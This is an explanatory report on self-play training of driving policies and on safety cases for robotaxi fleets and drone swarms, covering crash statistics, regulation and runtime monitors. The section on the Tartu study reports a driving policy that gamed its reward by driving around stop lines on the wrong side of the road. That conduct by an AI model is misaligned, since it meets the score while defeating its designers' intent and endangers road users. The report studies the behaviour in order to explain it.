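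Gigaflow gave the policy a list of nearby vehicles and their positions, with some noise added. A real car has to work these out from camera images, even in rain or low sun. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that they largely left this problem out, and that nobody can claim the method works in the physical world until someone has transferred the policy there. *TerraZero* adds that Gigaflow trained only on synthetic maps and gave all its road users the same kind of motion. The simulator varied their size and responsiveness but used one formula to move them all, including pedestrians.

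Later work has begun to add the cameras. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes policies that learn from simulated images. Learning from pixels by trial and error was too slow, so the researchers used a more efficient training method and then adapted the system to real images. The paper reports that the driving skills carried over to real-world benchmarks. This is a useful step, though a benchmark doesn't respond to the car as other drivers would.

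Training in simulation has already worked for real drones in some tasks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues cite a 2023 drone-racing system that reached the level of human champions in real flight, but it controlled a single drone. In a close formation, each drone flies through air disturbed by its neighbours' rotors. If a group of drones practised together in still air, the spacing they learned could therefore be too tight outdoors.

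### A second attempt in Tartu

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), at the University of Tartu in Estonia, tried a similar approach in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, using a map of their own city, where they hope to run a real car. Their two policies fell well short of Gigaflow. The more advanced one scored 29 out of 100 on one CARLA benchmark, compared with Gigaflow's 93. This doesn't refute the earlier result, because that policy had about a tenth as many parameters as Gigaflow and had practised for the equivalent of 57 years, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500.

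At some junctions, the stop line crossed only the policy's own lane, so the policy learned to avoid the red-light penalty by driving around the line on the wrong side of the road. Earning the score without doing what the designers wanted is called reward hacking. This behavior accounted for about 16% of the red-light violations the researchers inspected. Most of the rest happened because CARLA counts violations differently from the simulator used in training.

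The researchers also set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. The side road had a stop line, which they treated as a give-way sign. No cars collided, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene. The cars had evidently developed their own way of deciding which went first that hardly depended on the lines.

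This worked because both cars ran the same policy. If a person who obeys the sign replaced one of them, the two drivers' intentions would conflict in that same 59% of scenes. Both would intend to go if the person were on the main road, and both would intend to wait if the person were on the side road. One of them might react in time, but a test with two copies of the policy would not reveal the problem.

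### Uphill first or downhill first

The same thing can happen between two fleets. Suppose company A's cars learn by self-play that the uphill car goes first at a narrow gap on a hill, while company B's cars learn that the downhill car does. Each company tests its own cars against each other and finds no fault.

| Car going uphill | Car going downhill | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | The uphill car goes |
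| B | B | The downhill car goes |
| A | B | Both go |
| B | A | Both wait |

The scoring can't prevent this, because both conventions let the cars through safely and earn the same points. Small chance differences early in training may determine which one a policy learns. If a fraction *p* of the cars follow A's convention and cars meet at random, the share of meetings that go wrong is 2*p*(1 − *p*). With equal numbers of each, half of all meetings go wrong, and in half of those both cars go.

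Conventions can clash even within one company. If a new version of the software reverses the convention and 10% of the cars have it, 18% of meetings between the company's cars go wrong. The figure rises to 50% when half the fleet has the update and falls to zero when every car has it. A staged release limits the harm from most new faults, but this fault occurs only while the fleet is running both versions. Before such a release, engineers should test the new version in traffic made up of cars running the old one.

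A written rule would solve the case on the hill, and engineers could deduct points from any car that broke it. But drivers also rely on many conventions that no rule covers, such as how long to wait before trying again when two cars have stopped for each other. In Sisask and colleagues' experiments in CARLA, their car would pull out to pass a stopped vehicle and meet another coming towards it, and both would brake and stay stopped.

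### Tests with unfamiliar partners

Researchers can find hidden conventions by training several policies separately and pairing each with all the others. If a policy does well with copies of itself but badly with the others, it has probably learned conventions that depend on its partners.

Distelzweig and colleagues ran a broad test of this kind on 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings. The policy under test drove one car, and different kinds of driver controlled the other vehicles. The car scored zero if it caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal. Otherwise, it earned up to 100 for smooth, well-placed driving. The table gives the scores for a self-play policy and a hybrid, which uses simple driving rules and switches to the learned policy only when the rules produce no acceptable path.

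| Other vehicles | Self-play policy | Hybrid |
|---|---:|---:|
| Self-play cars | 59.5 | 59.4 |
| Cars that imitate human driving | 48.5 | 54.1 |
| Rule-based cars | 46.7 | 48.5 |
| Recorded human drivers | 38.8 | 41.7 |

Distelzweig and colleagues conclude that self-play policies overfit to the traffic they trained with, relying on its particular habits. The scores support this, but part of the drop occurs because recorded drivers follow their original path even if the car is in the way. Two purely rule-based systems also did worse among recorded drivers for this reason. The self-play policy still beat both systems in every kind of traffic. It had also trained with a simpler scoring system than Gigaflow's, and Gigaflow's varied drivers may prepare a policy better.

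The hybrid's advantage is encouraging because it appears mainly in unfamiliar traffic. Engineers can also inspect its rules more easily than a neural network, but the learned policy still takes over in the most difficult situations.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues looked for a way to keep self-play from inventing its own customs. They first trained a small policy to copy human drivers. They then ran self-play as usual, but added a penalty whenever the new policy's choices differed from those of the copy:

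total loss = self-play loss + λ × difference from the human copy

Training minimizes the total loss. The number λ determines how strongly the human example counts. When λ is zero, the method is ordinary self-play. If λ is very large, the policy only imitates people and learns little from practice.

In 10,000 scenes with recorded human drivers, vehicles trained by ordinary self-play caused a collision in 2.1%. Adding 30 minutes of recorded human driving to the training lowered the rate to 0.7%, and three hours lowered it to 0.6%. The collisions were also milder. With ordinary self-play, roughly 50 changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 mph (24 km/h), enough to make serious injury much more likely, compared with about one with the human data. Part of the reason is that the vehicles trained by ordinary self-play drove very fast, finishing their trips in 38 time steps on average instead of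 64.

*SPACeR* (2025), an earlier system, also steers self-play towards human behaviour, but uses a large model trained on recorded driving. The newer system's smaller data requirement is attractive because a company could record half an hour of driving in every new city. The policy would still need testing in each city, because half an hour of driving may not include conditions such as narrow hill roads.

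Policies trained only against recordings of human drivers caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with recorded drivers, but in 0.8% to 1.2% of scenes with copies of themselves. A robotaxi in a busy district will meet both people and other robotaxis, so it needs practice with each. Cornelisse and colleagues also caution that recorded drivers can't react, so results with them may not carry over to the road. In the 200 hardest scenes, even the policies that used human data caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

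### Baidu's Apollo World

Baidu may already be using something similar in a commercial service. On 3 November 2026, it presented Apollo World, a simulator that generates up to 100,000 km of driving a day, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. Gigaflow covered 72 times that distance in an hour, but it left out the camera and lidar (laser-scanning) data that Apollo World generates. Baidu says it uses Apollo World to train the Apollo Go fleet.

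In older simulators, pedestrians and cars often followed a script. Baidu's Apollo World models them as AI agents that make decisions and react to the robotaxi, according to HK01's *百度披露Apollo World世界模型 無人車虛擬世界路測1天抵現實3年*. If the robotaxi slows down or changes lanes, the vehicles around it may respond differently each time, which should make for better practice than a script. Neither report explains how the agents learned to drive, so it is unclear whether Baidu uses self-play.

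That detail matters because Baidu also uses Apollo World for testing. Wang Liang, the company's chief architect for intelligent driving, described such a simulator as a professional "examiner". If Baidu trained the simulator's traffic alongside the robotaxi, both could share a convention that real drivers don't follow, and the robotaxi would still pass. The risk grows as the service expands to places where drivers have different habits. IT之家's *百度李彦宏：无人驾驶出租车安全记录大约是人类司机的 10 倍* (2026) reported that Apollo Go runs driverless cars in Dubai and is testing in London and Switzerland. Baidu could reduce the risk by testing with traffic that an outside group had trained, or with recordings from each city.

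### What a version number leaves out

With self-play, engineers train the model centrally and release it like any other software, so the operating company can know exactly which version each car runs. But two cars running the same version could drive very differently. Gigaflow's single policy can be cautious or aggressive depending on a few settings, one of which makes it more willing to run red lights. The company therefore needs to control and record the settings as carefully as the software.

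Tracing a behaviour to its source is harder when cars learn through practice than when they learn from recordings, which engineers can search for the clips that led a car to pass a school bus. In Tartu, no clip or line of code made the main-road car give way. The habit emerged over the equivalent of decades of practice, and retraining the policy from a different random start might produce the opposite habit. The researchers could discourage the habit with a new penalty, but would then have to check what the cars did instead.

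A test of one car is also a poor guide to how a group will behave. In the Tartu training, Sisask and colleagues gave each vehicle a random penalty for collisions, between 0 and 1. By chance, about 19% of pairs would include at least one vehicle with a penalty below 0.1, but such vehicles were involved in 49% of collisions. The other driver's level of care made little difference. An operating company that tested a careful car only among other careful cars would overestimate the car's safety in mixed traffic.

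Remote operators would have trouble with these failures too. If two robotaxis from different companies both stop at the narrow gap, each may appear to be giving way normally, and it may be some time before either requests help. When one does, its operator can tell it to go but has no control over the other car, whose operator may be sending the same instruction.

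## How robotaxi companies argue that their fleets are under control

Tests of single cars can miss failures that appear only when many cars meet or need help at once. To show that its whole fleet is under control, a company usually writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), a paper written for Waymo, explains that the method comes from older industries, which often adopted it after a disaster.

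A safety case uses an argument to connect a claim to evidence. For example, a company may claim that its cars stop at red lights, and offer 10,000 test runs without a failure as evidence. For the argument, the company has to explain why those runs represent the junctions its cars will meet. If all the runs took place in daylight, the evidence is accurate but doesn't show that the cars stop at red lights at night.

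The main standard for self-driving cars is UL 4600, from the American standards body UL. It lists topics that a company must consider in its safety case but lets the company choose the format. Its definition requires a safety case to show that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The definition doesn't mention remote staff, but if a robotaxi service depends on operators, they are part of the application and the safety case should cover them.

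### A short safety case for operators

Suppose a company runs 800 robotaxis in one city and claims that, within three minutes of any car needing help, operators can bring it to a place where it blocks neither traffic nor emergency crews. The claim depends on six parts. The figures are invented, and the times leave one minute for the car to move.

| Part | Claim | Evidence needed | What would defeat it |
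|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company notices the problem within 20 seconds | Trials with planted faults, including some that the car's software misses | Cars that go wrong without requesting help |
| Link | Operators can reach a car anywhere in the service area | Signal maps, and trials with one mobile network switched off | A server that every connection depends on |
| Staffing | An operator takes each request within 60 seconds | Unannounced drills that simulate a citywide emergency | Requests that arrive faster than in any drill |
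| Interface | The operator chooses a safe move within 40 seconds | Replays of real scenes with known answers | An ambiguous question, or a picture that hides the hazard |
| Training | Every operator on shift can handle rare situations | Regular tests at every operations centre | New software that makes old experience misleading |
| Fallback | A car without a link reaches a safe place by itself | Tests that cut the link on fast roads, on bridges and at junctions | A car that stops in a traffic lane |

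The last column matters most, because anyone can collect favourable evidence. Safety engineers call each entry in it a defeater, meaning a reason the claim could be false even though the evidence for it is true. For example, a year of quick answers on ordinary days doesn't support the staffing claim if the drills never included a power cut.

The parts also have to work together. If each of the first five works 99% of the time, independently of the others, all five work in 0.99⁵ ≈ 95% of cases. In an emergency that affects all 800 cars, about 40 would need the fallback. If the fallback also works 99% of the time, roughly one request in 2,000 ends with a car in a bad place.

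Multiplying the percentages gives a far too optimistic result if one event can damage several parts. A power cut, for example, can weaken the mobile network, greatly increase the number of requests and disrupt the cars at the same junctions. The company therefore needs at least one drill in which several parts fail together.

### What Waymo has published

A 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues describes how Waymo builds the safety case for its cars. They call it "a methods paper, not a results paper," though The Verge's summary of an article by Hawkins, *Waymo is taking on the task of writing a safety case*, described it as presenting the safety case itself.

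Each entry in Waymo's internal table lists the context, argument, evidence, limitations, and alternatives that the company rejected. For every test method, the company has to justify the pass mark and show that the cars meet it. The case covers the whole ride service, including remote assistance and roadside crews, so in principle it can address every part of the example above.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, went further and published the 12 criteria that Waymo reviews before a release. Most concern crashes, traffic rules, cybersecurity or engineering checks. Two bear more directly on control of the fleet:

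- **Impeded progress** compares the predicted rates of improper stops, slow driving and strandings (after which someone has to retrieve the car) with target rates. It includes delays to other vehicles and stops near fast roads.
- **Field safety** covers monitoring of the cars in service, with the power to suspend all or part of it.

A safety board makes the final decision on releasing the software. Besides approving or rejecting a release, it can limit the fleet's mileage, divide that mileage among cities and release the software in stages. Several of these options would limit the damage from a fault that the vehicles share.

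None of the 12 criteria specifically covers how fast operators respond. The paper only briefly describes the separate reviews of operational readiness and incident management, which are meant to confirm that the company can support a release. It also leaves out the numerical targets, on the grounds that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Without those targets, an outsider can't tell whether Waymo would accept ten strandings per million miles or a thousand.

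Waymo (2025) said that no self-driving company had previously shared this much detail about its safety processes. Aurora has also shared the structure and topics of its safety case, and Gatik, which develops driverless lorries, has shared a framework for having its case assessed. A safety case's structure shows which questions a company considers, but readers would need the evidence to judge the answers. Waymo's evidence remains in internal documents.

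### What the outside auditors checked

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has audited Waymo's safety case and remote assistance programmes. According to Waymo (2025), which announced the results in November, the auditors reviewed the documents behind the safety case, interviewed staff and spent several days observing remote assistance. They found that the safety case programme followed an international standard, ISO 15026-2, and that both programmes followed best practices from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group.

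This is useful evidence that Waymo follows its written procedures, but weaker evidence for the staffing claim, because the announcement mentions no test of how operators cope with a surge. A month later, operators could not cope with the surge during the San Francisco blackout. TÜV SÜD had also reviewed Waymo's programme for first responders, as Waymo (2024) announced a year before the blackout.

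Another limitation is the standard used for comparison. In the 2024 announcement, Waymo's head of safety best practices said that the company had spent years "informing industry best practices". An auditor who compares Waymo with practices that Waymo helped to shape may miss what the whole industry has overlooked. A city fire department might have asked first how long callers to the hotline wait for an answer when hundreds of cars are stuck.

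### The crash record

Waymo is much more open about its crash data than about its safety case. It says that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin and the San Francisco and Atlanta areas. It compares their crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The counts below are approximate, and some are calculated from the published reductions in crashes.

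| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| Injured pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

Waymo's crash figures come from reports that federal rules require, and the figures for human drivers come from police records. Both include crashes that were the other driver's fault. Since Waymo works mostly in busy districts, where people crash more often, the company adjusts the human figures to match where its cars drive. It also raises the human injury figure because NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without that last adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

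A common objection to robotaxi injury figures is that the cars often drive empty, with nobody inside to be hurt. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer, though empty seats could still account for a smaller part of the drop in injury crashes.

Outside researchers have confirmed that Waymo's cars generally crash less often than human drivers. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, a research institute funded by American insurers, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes. Crashes of all kinds were 68% lower overall, with reductions ranging from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, on a small sample. A journalist quoted in The Argument's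 *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* agreed that outsiders should do more of the analysis but said that nobody else had "picked up the baton". The IIHS study provides at least some of that outside analysis.

There is a sharper dispute over which human drivers the cars should be compared with. The group Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have more crashes with serious injuries or deaths per mile than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars, but fewer injury crashes overall. Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, rejects the claim. By Waymo's count, its cars have about one such serious crash every 90 million miles, which would be extremely hard for any human fleet to beat, so the two sides may be counting different things. Waymo's count could still rise, because the company classifies serious crashes from police reports and marks a case as unknown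 if it can't get the report in time.

The figures are also weaker evidence about stopped cars than they seem. Waymo's injury crashes at junctions fell by 96%, but its rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. Robotaxis can't do much about an inattentive driver behind them, but their unexpected stops may contribute to these crashes.

Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes that a stopped robotaxi causes without being touched, because police data on human drivers doesn't count untouched vehicles either. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a motorway crash in which a driver tried to go round a Waymo car and hit a pickup truck, which then fell more than 15 feet (about 5 metres) onto the road below. The comparison would exclude that crash anyway because it covers only surface streets.

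### The rule of three

Serious crashes are so rare that the number of miles matters as much as the number of crashes. If a fleet drives *n* miles and crashes happen at random at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none is

e^(−*rn*)

The 95% upper bound on the event rate *r* is the highest rate still reasonably consistent with seeing no events in *n* miles. At that rate, the chance of seeing none is 5%, so *rn* = ln 20 ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

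Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because its cars had none there. Those three results differ in strength because Waymo's cars drove a different number of miles in each city. By the statistical rule of three, if a fleet has no serious crashes in n million miles, the 95% upper limit on its true crash rate is about 3/n per million miles.

| City | Miles driven | Upper bound for Waymo | Human benchmark |
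|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, even the upper bound on Waymo's rate of serious crashes is less than a third of the human rate. Waymo has had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but it has driven too few miles there to rule out that it is more dangerous than human drivers and has been lucky. Its record elsewhere makes that unlikely.

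The 3 rises with the number of events, so the bound is 4.7/*n* after one event, 6.3/*n* after two and 10.5/*n* after five. For all five areas together, three serious crashes give an upper bound of 7.8 crashes over the same distance. That is still 87% below the 58 expected of human drivers, so Waymo's claim about serious crashes is well supported.

Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower, a fleet needs to drive 300 million miles without a death, about 470 million with one death, or just over a billion with five. Koopman has made this lack of data a central criticism. The summary of the Center for Auto Safety's podcast episode *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman* says that Waymo's safety claims are "short about a billion miles of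 data". The arithmetic supports a figure of that size for deaths, but it doesn't undermine the results for injuries.

### Why a good average can hide a bad day

During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars made 1,593 long stops, all in one part of the city on the same day. The fleet was driving about two million miles a week at the time. Averaged over three months, those stops come to one every 16,000 miles, or about one per car every six months. A manager who saw only the quarterly rate might well approve it, because the rate doesn't show that the stops happened together.

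Waymo's criterion for impeded progress measures the length of stops against how much the cars drive, so it may miss cases where many cars stop together. The paper doesn't give enough detail to show whether the company also checks for this. It could do so by setting a limit on the number of cars stopped at once in any district.

Crash statistics also leave out harm that robotaxis cause without crashing. If a robotaxi blocks a fire engine and a house burns down, the delay isn't included in the injury rate, even if someone dies because of it.

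More driving doesn't solve this problem, because the rule of three applies only to independent chances to fail. In a fleet of 3,000 cars that share a server, a server fault is one event, however many cars it stops. The company should count days of service instead of miles. If it has run for 1,000 days without a citywide stoppage, the upper bound on the rate of stoppages is 3/1,000 a day, or about one a year. Tripling the fleet would triple the miles driven each day without lowering that bound.

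Drills provide evidence faster. After 30 surprise drills without a failure, the company can say with 95% confidence that operators would fail in no more than about one emergency in ten. To show a rate of no more than one in 100, it would need about 300 drills without a failure, each as hard as a real emergency. Companies are unlikely to run that many, so they also need safeguards that don't depend on operators, such as cars that park themselves.

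### When an update should reopen the argument

Waymo's crash record combines many versions of its software. Waymo argues that splitting the miles would leave too few for each version, and that researchers do the same when they study automatic braking. Combining versions is reasonable for measuring the overall effect on road safety, but a record from older software can't show that the latest release is safe, as Waymo's school bus recall demonstrated.

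Favarò and colleagues (2025) tie each approval to a particular configuration, which includes the software, the vehicle, the places where it will drive and the size of the deployment. By that standard, a company needs to review its safety case again when its fleet grows by half, even if the software stays the same.

For the example of 800 cars, the company could write the triggers down in advance:

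- A new driving model reopens detection, fallback and training, because the cars may now fail in different ways.
- A 10% larger fleet, or a 10% rise in requests per car, reopens staffing.
- A new district or mobile network reopens the link and the fallback.
- A new screen or a reworded question reopens the interface.

A trigger for staffing might have prompted Waymo to review its confirmation checks at dark traffic lights before the blackout.

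After a small change, engineers can list the claims whose evidence depends on the part they changed and repeat only the tests that support them. A new colour for the app's booking button, for example, affects none of the six claims. The effects of retraining a neural network are much harder to confine. Training it to handle roadworks can also change how it responds to buses, so the company should repeat all the driving tests.

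California has required Waymo to submit its passenger safety plan for review when its permitted operating conditions changed. The state's DMV expanded those conditions in January 2024, and eight days later Waymo sent the Public Utilities Commission an updated plan for approval in *Advice Letter 0002 (Tier 2)* (2024). Waymo made a later filing after a November 2025 amendment to the conditions. A faulty software update would not have triggered the same review if the cars stayed within the permitted conditions.

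### Who should judge the safety case

Koopman led the drafting of UL 4600, so he doesn't object to safety cases as such, but he has long argued that companies should not be the only judges of their own. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is more sceptical of the method. She is concerned that people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that confirms it, a problem Favarò and colleagues discuss in their 2023 paper.

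Waymo says that one team runs the tests and a different team of certified safety experts writes the safety case. The testers then check the case for accuracy, and another reviewer checks it for bias. The writers must also record counter-arguments and explain why they rejected them. These precautions are sensible, but all of these people work for Waymo, and a reviewer who blocks a release delays their employer's expansion. TÜV SÜD, an outside company, also conducted an audit, but it concentrated on the process.

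In 2021, Waymo proposed that regulation should begin with companies certifying their own safety cases. Companies have a fair argument against publishing a full case, which could reveal trade secrets or show an attacker where the system is weak. A regulator could instead read the case in confidence and publish its conclusions, along with a few results that reveal little sensitive information, such as the longest wait in each emergency drill.

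### What the law asks for

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles, a person who can switch off the automated driving and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. The vehicle's keeper, usually the company, must make sure that someone carries out these duties. If the radio link breaks, the car must by itself reach a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as a stop in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. A company whose cars stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, as Baidu's did in Wuhan, would have to explain why they could not reach a safer place.

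Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives these duties to companies. One company is responsible for how the vehicle drives. A licensed "no-user-in-charge operator", which may be the same company, must detect and handle problems during journeys when nobody aboard is responsible for driving. The Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations, and in 2025 the government aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. Neither the German nor the British Act sets a ratio of operators to vehicles.

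The British Act also holds self-driving cars to the safety standard of careful and competent human drivers. Waymo's crash figures compare its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so they don't show directly that the cars would meet that standard. Waymo uses a model of an attentive, sober driver in its simulated tests, but it can't compare real crash rates in the same way because nobody records how many miles attentive, sober people drive.

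Drafts of the UN regulation on automated driving come closest to UL 4600. Under them, manufacturers would present a safety case, and authorities would audit the manufacturers' safety management and monitor vehicles in use. Someone outside the company would then have a reason to read the whole argument, although how well they checked it would depend on the expertise of each country's authority.

After robotaxis blocked emergency crews, Texas introduced rules that require companies to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A plan is easy to file, so its value depends on whether officials test it.

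California's 2026 rules are easier to check because they set time limits for answering emergency crews and for directing cars out of a closed area. These limits correspond to parts of the example safety case. A company could still answer every call in time and then take half an hour to move the car, so a good test would time both the answer and the car's departure. A city could run one by calling the hotline unannounced on a busy evening and timing how long a chosen car takes to clear the street.

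## How a drone swarm's safety is argued

A safety case for a drone swarm has to cover both how each drone flies and how the drones affect one another. *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), a survey of drones that follow instructions in ordinary language, calls safety guarantees for whole swarms an open research problem.

### How safe drones can make an unsafe swarm

Suppose that when two drones meet head-on, the one with the lower number climbs 5 metres and the other holds its height. This rule works every time in tests with two drones. But if a third drone is flying 5 metres above them, the climbing drone collides with it, even though all three have followed their instructions.

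The number of possible encounters also grows much faster than the swarm. *N* drones form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 drones have 45 pairs and 100 drones have 4,950.

Avoiding collisions can itself cause problems. In the DARPA exercises, blocked drones used up their batteries hovering. In a crowded enough space, robots may enter what engineers call livelock, where they spend nearly all their time dodging each other and finish no work, even though every one of them is moving and functioning properly.

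Engineers call a swarm's behaviour emergent when it arises from interactions between the drones and nobody programmed it into any of them. Some of it is useful. *Hierarchical Framework for Optimizing Wildfire Surveillance and Suppression using Human-Autonomous Teaming* (2024) describes drones that moved aside for a crewed aircraft and then returned, followed one another in circles, and flew one above the other to get both a wide and a close view of the fire. Tests of a single drone would not reveal these behaviours, because it would have no other aircraft to react to.

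### AERoS and the robot cloakroom

Most safety standards for robots cover individual machines. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, propose a process for the whole swarm, which they adapted from guidance on machine learning. Their example is a public cloakroom where robots store and fetch jackets at events for 50 to 10,000 people. The process is meant for flying swarms too. Each of its six stages contributes part of the safety case:

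1. Scope: engineers describe the swarm, its surroundings and its hazards. They trace how a fault in one robot can affect its neighbours and then the whole swarm, for example by blocking an exit route.
2. Requirements: they set numerical limits for normal running, partial failure and the worst acceptable case. Robots within 3 metres of a visitor, for example, must stay below 0.25 metres per second.
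3. Data: they decide what to measure and which conditions to test, including failed radios and sloping floors.
4. Behaviour: they write rules for the individual robot, or let a program evolve them, and check whether the group does what they want.
5. Verification: they choose a method for each requirement. Physical or simulated tests suit a broken wheel motor, while a mathematical model can estimate how often robots stand still for too long.
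6. Deployment: they list the differences they expect between testing and real use. They then try the complete swarm in a controlled area, with a way to shut all of it down.

If a stage reveals a problem, the engineers go back to an earlier one.

Two of the cloakroom requirements concern the operator. One trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots, and fewer than five robots may request help at once. The cap keeps the workload manageable, but if eight robots get stuck, four have to wait before they can request help. Robots must also be within 5 metres of the operator's terminal to report to it, so the operator may not know that those four need help.

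Abeywickrama and colleagues left a complete worked example for later, but they tested part of the cloakroom scenario in a follow-up, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2024). They put five robots in an arena 3.7 metres square and required them to stay out of a zone in front of the fire exit. They ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, 10 in a detailed one and five with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also gave the simulation data to a model checker, a program that searches a mathematical model for any sequence of events that breaks a rule.

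The robots broke the fire-exit rule in both simulators and in the real arena, which is unsurprising because they wandered at random and had no information about where the exit was. In the real trials, a robot was in the forbidden zone for 73 seconds on average, compared with 46 in the detailed simulator. The problem showed up in simulation but looked smaller there, although with only five real trials, chance may account for some of the difference.

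The robots in the simple simulator also showed signs of livelock, since they were avoiding things more often than they were searching, lifting or delivering. The researchers plan to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour.

Another requirement is that fewer than 10% of the robots may stand still for more than 10 seconds outside the delivery area. This allows up to nine robots to do so in a swarm of 100, but none in this group of five, where one robot is 20% of the total. A change in swarm size should therefore prompt a review of the safety argument.

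### Runtime assurance step by step

AERoS relies mainly on work done before the swarm enters service. Runtime assurance adds a check while the drones are flying. The usual design, called Simplex, works like this:

1. A complex controller, such as a learned model, proposes a command.
2. A simple monitor predicts where that command would take the drone by the next check.
3. If the drone would still be in a safe state, the command goes through unchanged.
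4. Otherwise, a trusted backup takes over, for example by braking.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the choice as a formula, which in words is:

command used = proposed command, if the predicted next state is safe; otherwise, the backup command

The complex controller can also be a human pilot, as *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains. One of its examples is Auto GCAS, whose backup rolls the aircraft and pulls up to keep it from flying into the ground.

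A state counts as safe only if the backup can still prevent an accident from there. A drone flying towards a wall at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If the monitor takes up to 0.3 seconds to check and switch, the drone can travel another 3 metres, so the monitor has to act at least 13 metres from the wall. At 8 metres, the drone is already in an unsafe state because it can't stop in time.

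Engineers can prove that such a backup works for every permitted speed and distance, because the rule is short and the proof doesn't depend on what the complex controller does. But the proof relies on the braking figure. If a tailwind cuts the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 12.5 metres to stop instead of 10 and hits the wall. The proof also can't show that the distance sensor is accurate, that engineers have thought of every hazard, or that the drone is searching the correct building.

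A cautious monitor also hinders the mission. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) explain that Simplex can give the complex controller only as much freedom as the backup's proven safe region allows. They widen that region by choosing between several backups to suit the situation. In their tests, this kept a mobile robot safe when they injected faults and when they used a controller trained by imitation.

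In a swarm, one drone's backup controller can endanger the next drone, since braking suddenly leaves less room for the one behind. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) offers a way to reason about this, although it covers the parts of a single system. Each part has a contract, which is a guarantee that holds as long as the other parts keep theirs, and together the contracts imply a rule for the whole system. In a swarm, each drone might guarantee never to brake harder than a set limit, on the assumption that the drone ahead does the same. That assumption fails if the drone ahead hits a tree, because the impact stops it faster than the limit allows.

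### Eight drones ordered to the same point

In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tested a monitor of this kind outdoors. About twice a second, each drone calculated a box containing everywhere it could be during the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. A drone whose box overlapped another's stopped and hovered until the ground station gave the all-clear.

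To test the monitor, the researchers ordered all the drones to the same position and height. The drones braked and did not collide. The campaign comprised 140 flights by individual drones, including six flights of the full swarm of eight. Such evidence is rare. Of the 330 papers on swarms and groups of robots that the researchers surveyed, only 8% included outdoor experiments, and 1% reported flying more than three drones outdoors.

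The radio was the weak point, because each drone received only about 60% of the messages it should have. If a drone has time to receive four messages before it must brake, and each has an independent 40% chance of being lost, the chance of missing all four is 0.4⁴, or about 2.6%. Real losses tend to come in runs, which makes missing all four more likely. Phillips and colleagues calculated that the onboard computers could handle 3,968 drones, but they expect the radio network to fail with far fewer.

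### The Mälardalen model

In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026) at Mälardalen University in Sweden try to support a numerical safety target like those used for airliners. They imagine a swarm searching for a missing person over a sparsely populated area, out of its operator's sight.

They classify the mission with SORA, a risk assessment method for drones from an international group of aviation authorities. It comes out as SAIL IV, a medium-risk class that requires compliance with recognised airworthiness standards. The researchers then take their targets from civil aviation:

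| Hazard | Target, per flight hour |
|---|---:|
| Several drones collide with each other or the ground | Below 1 in 1 billion |
| An outsider takes control of the swarm | Below 1 in 1 billion |
| One drone crashes out of control | Below 1 in 10 million |
| A drone loses its command link | Below 1 in 100,000 |
| The swarm fails to find the person | Below 1 in 1,000 |

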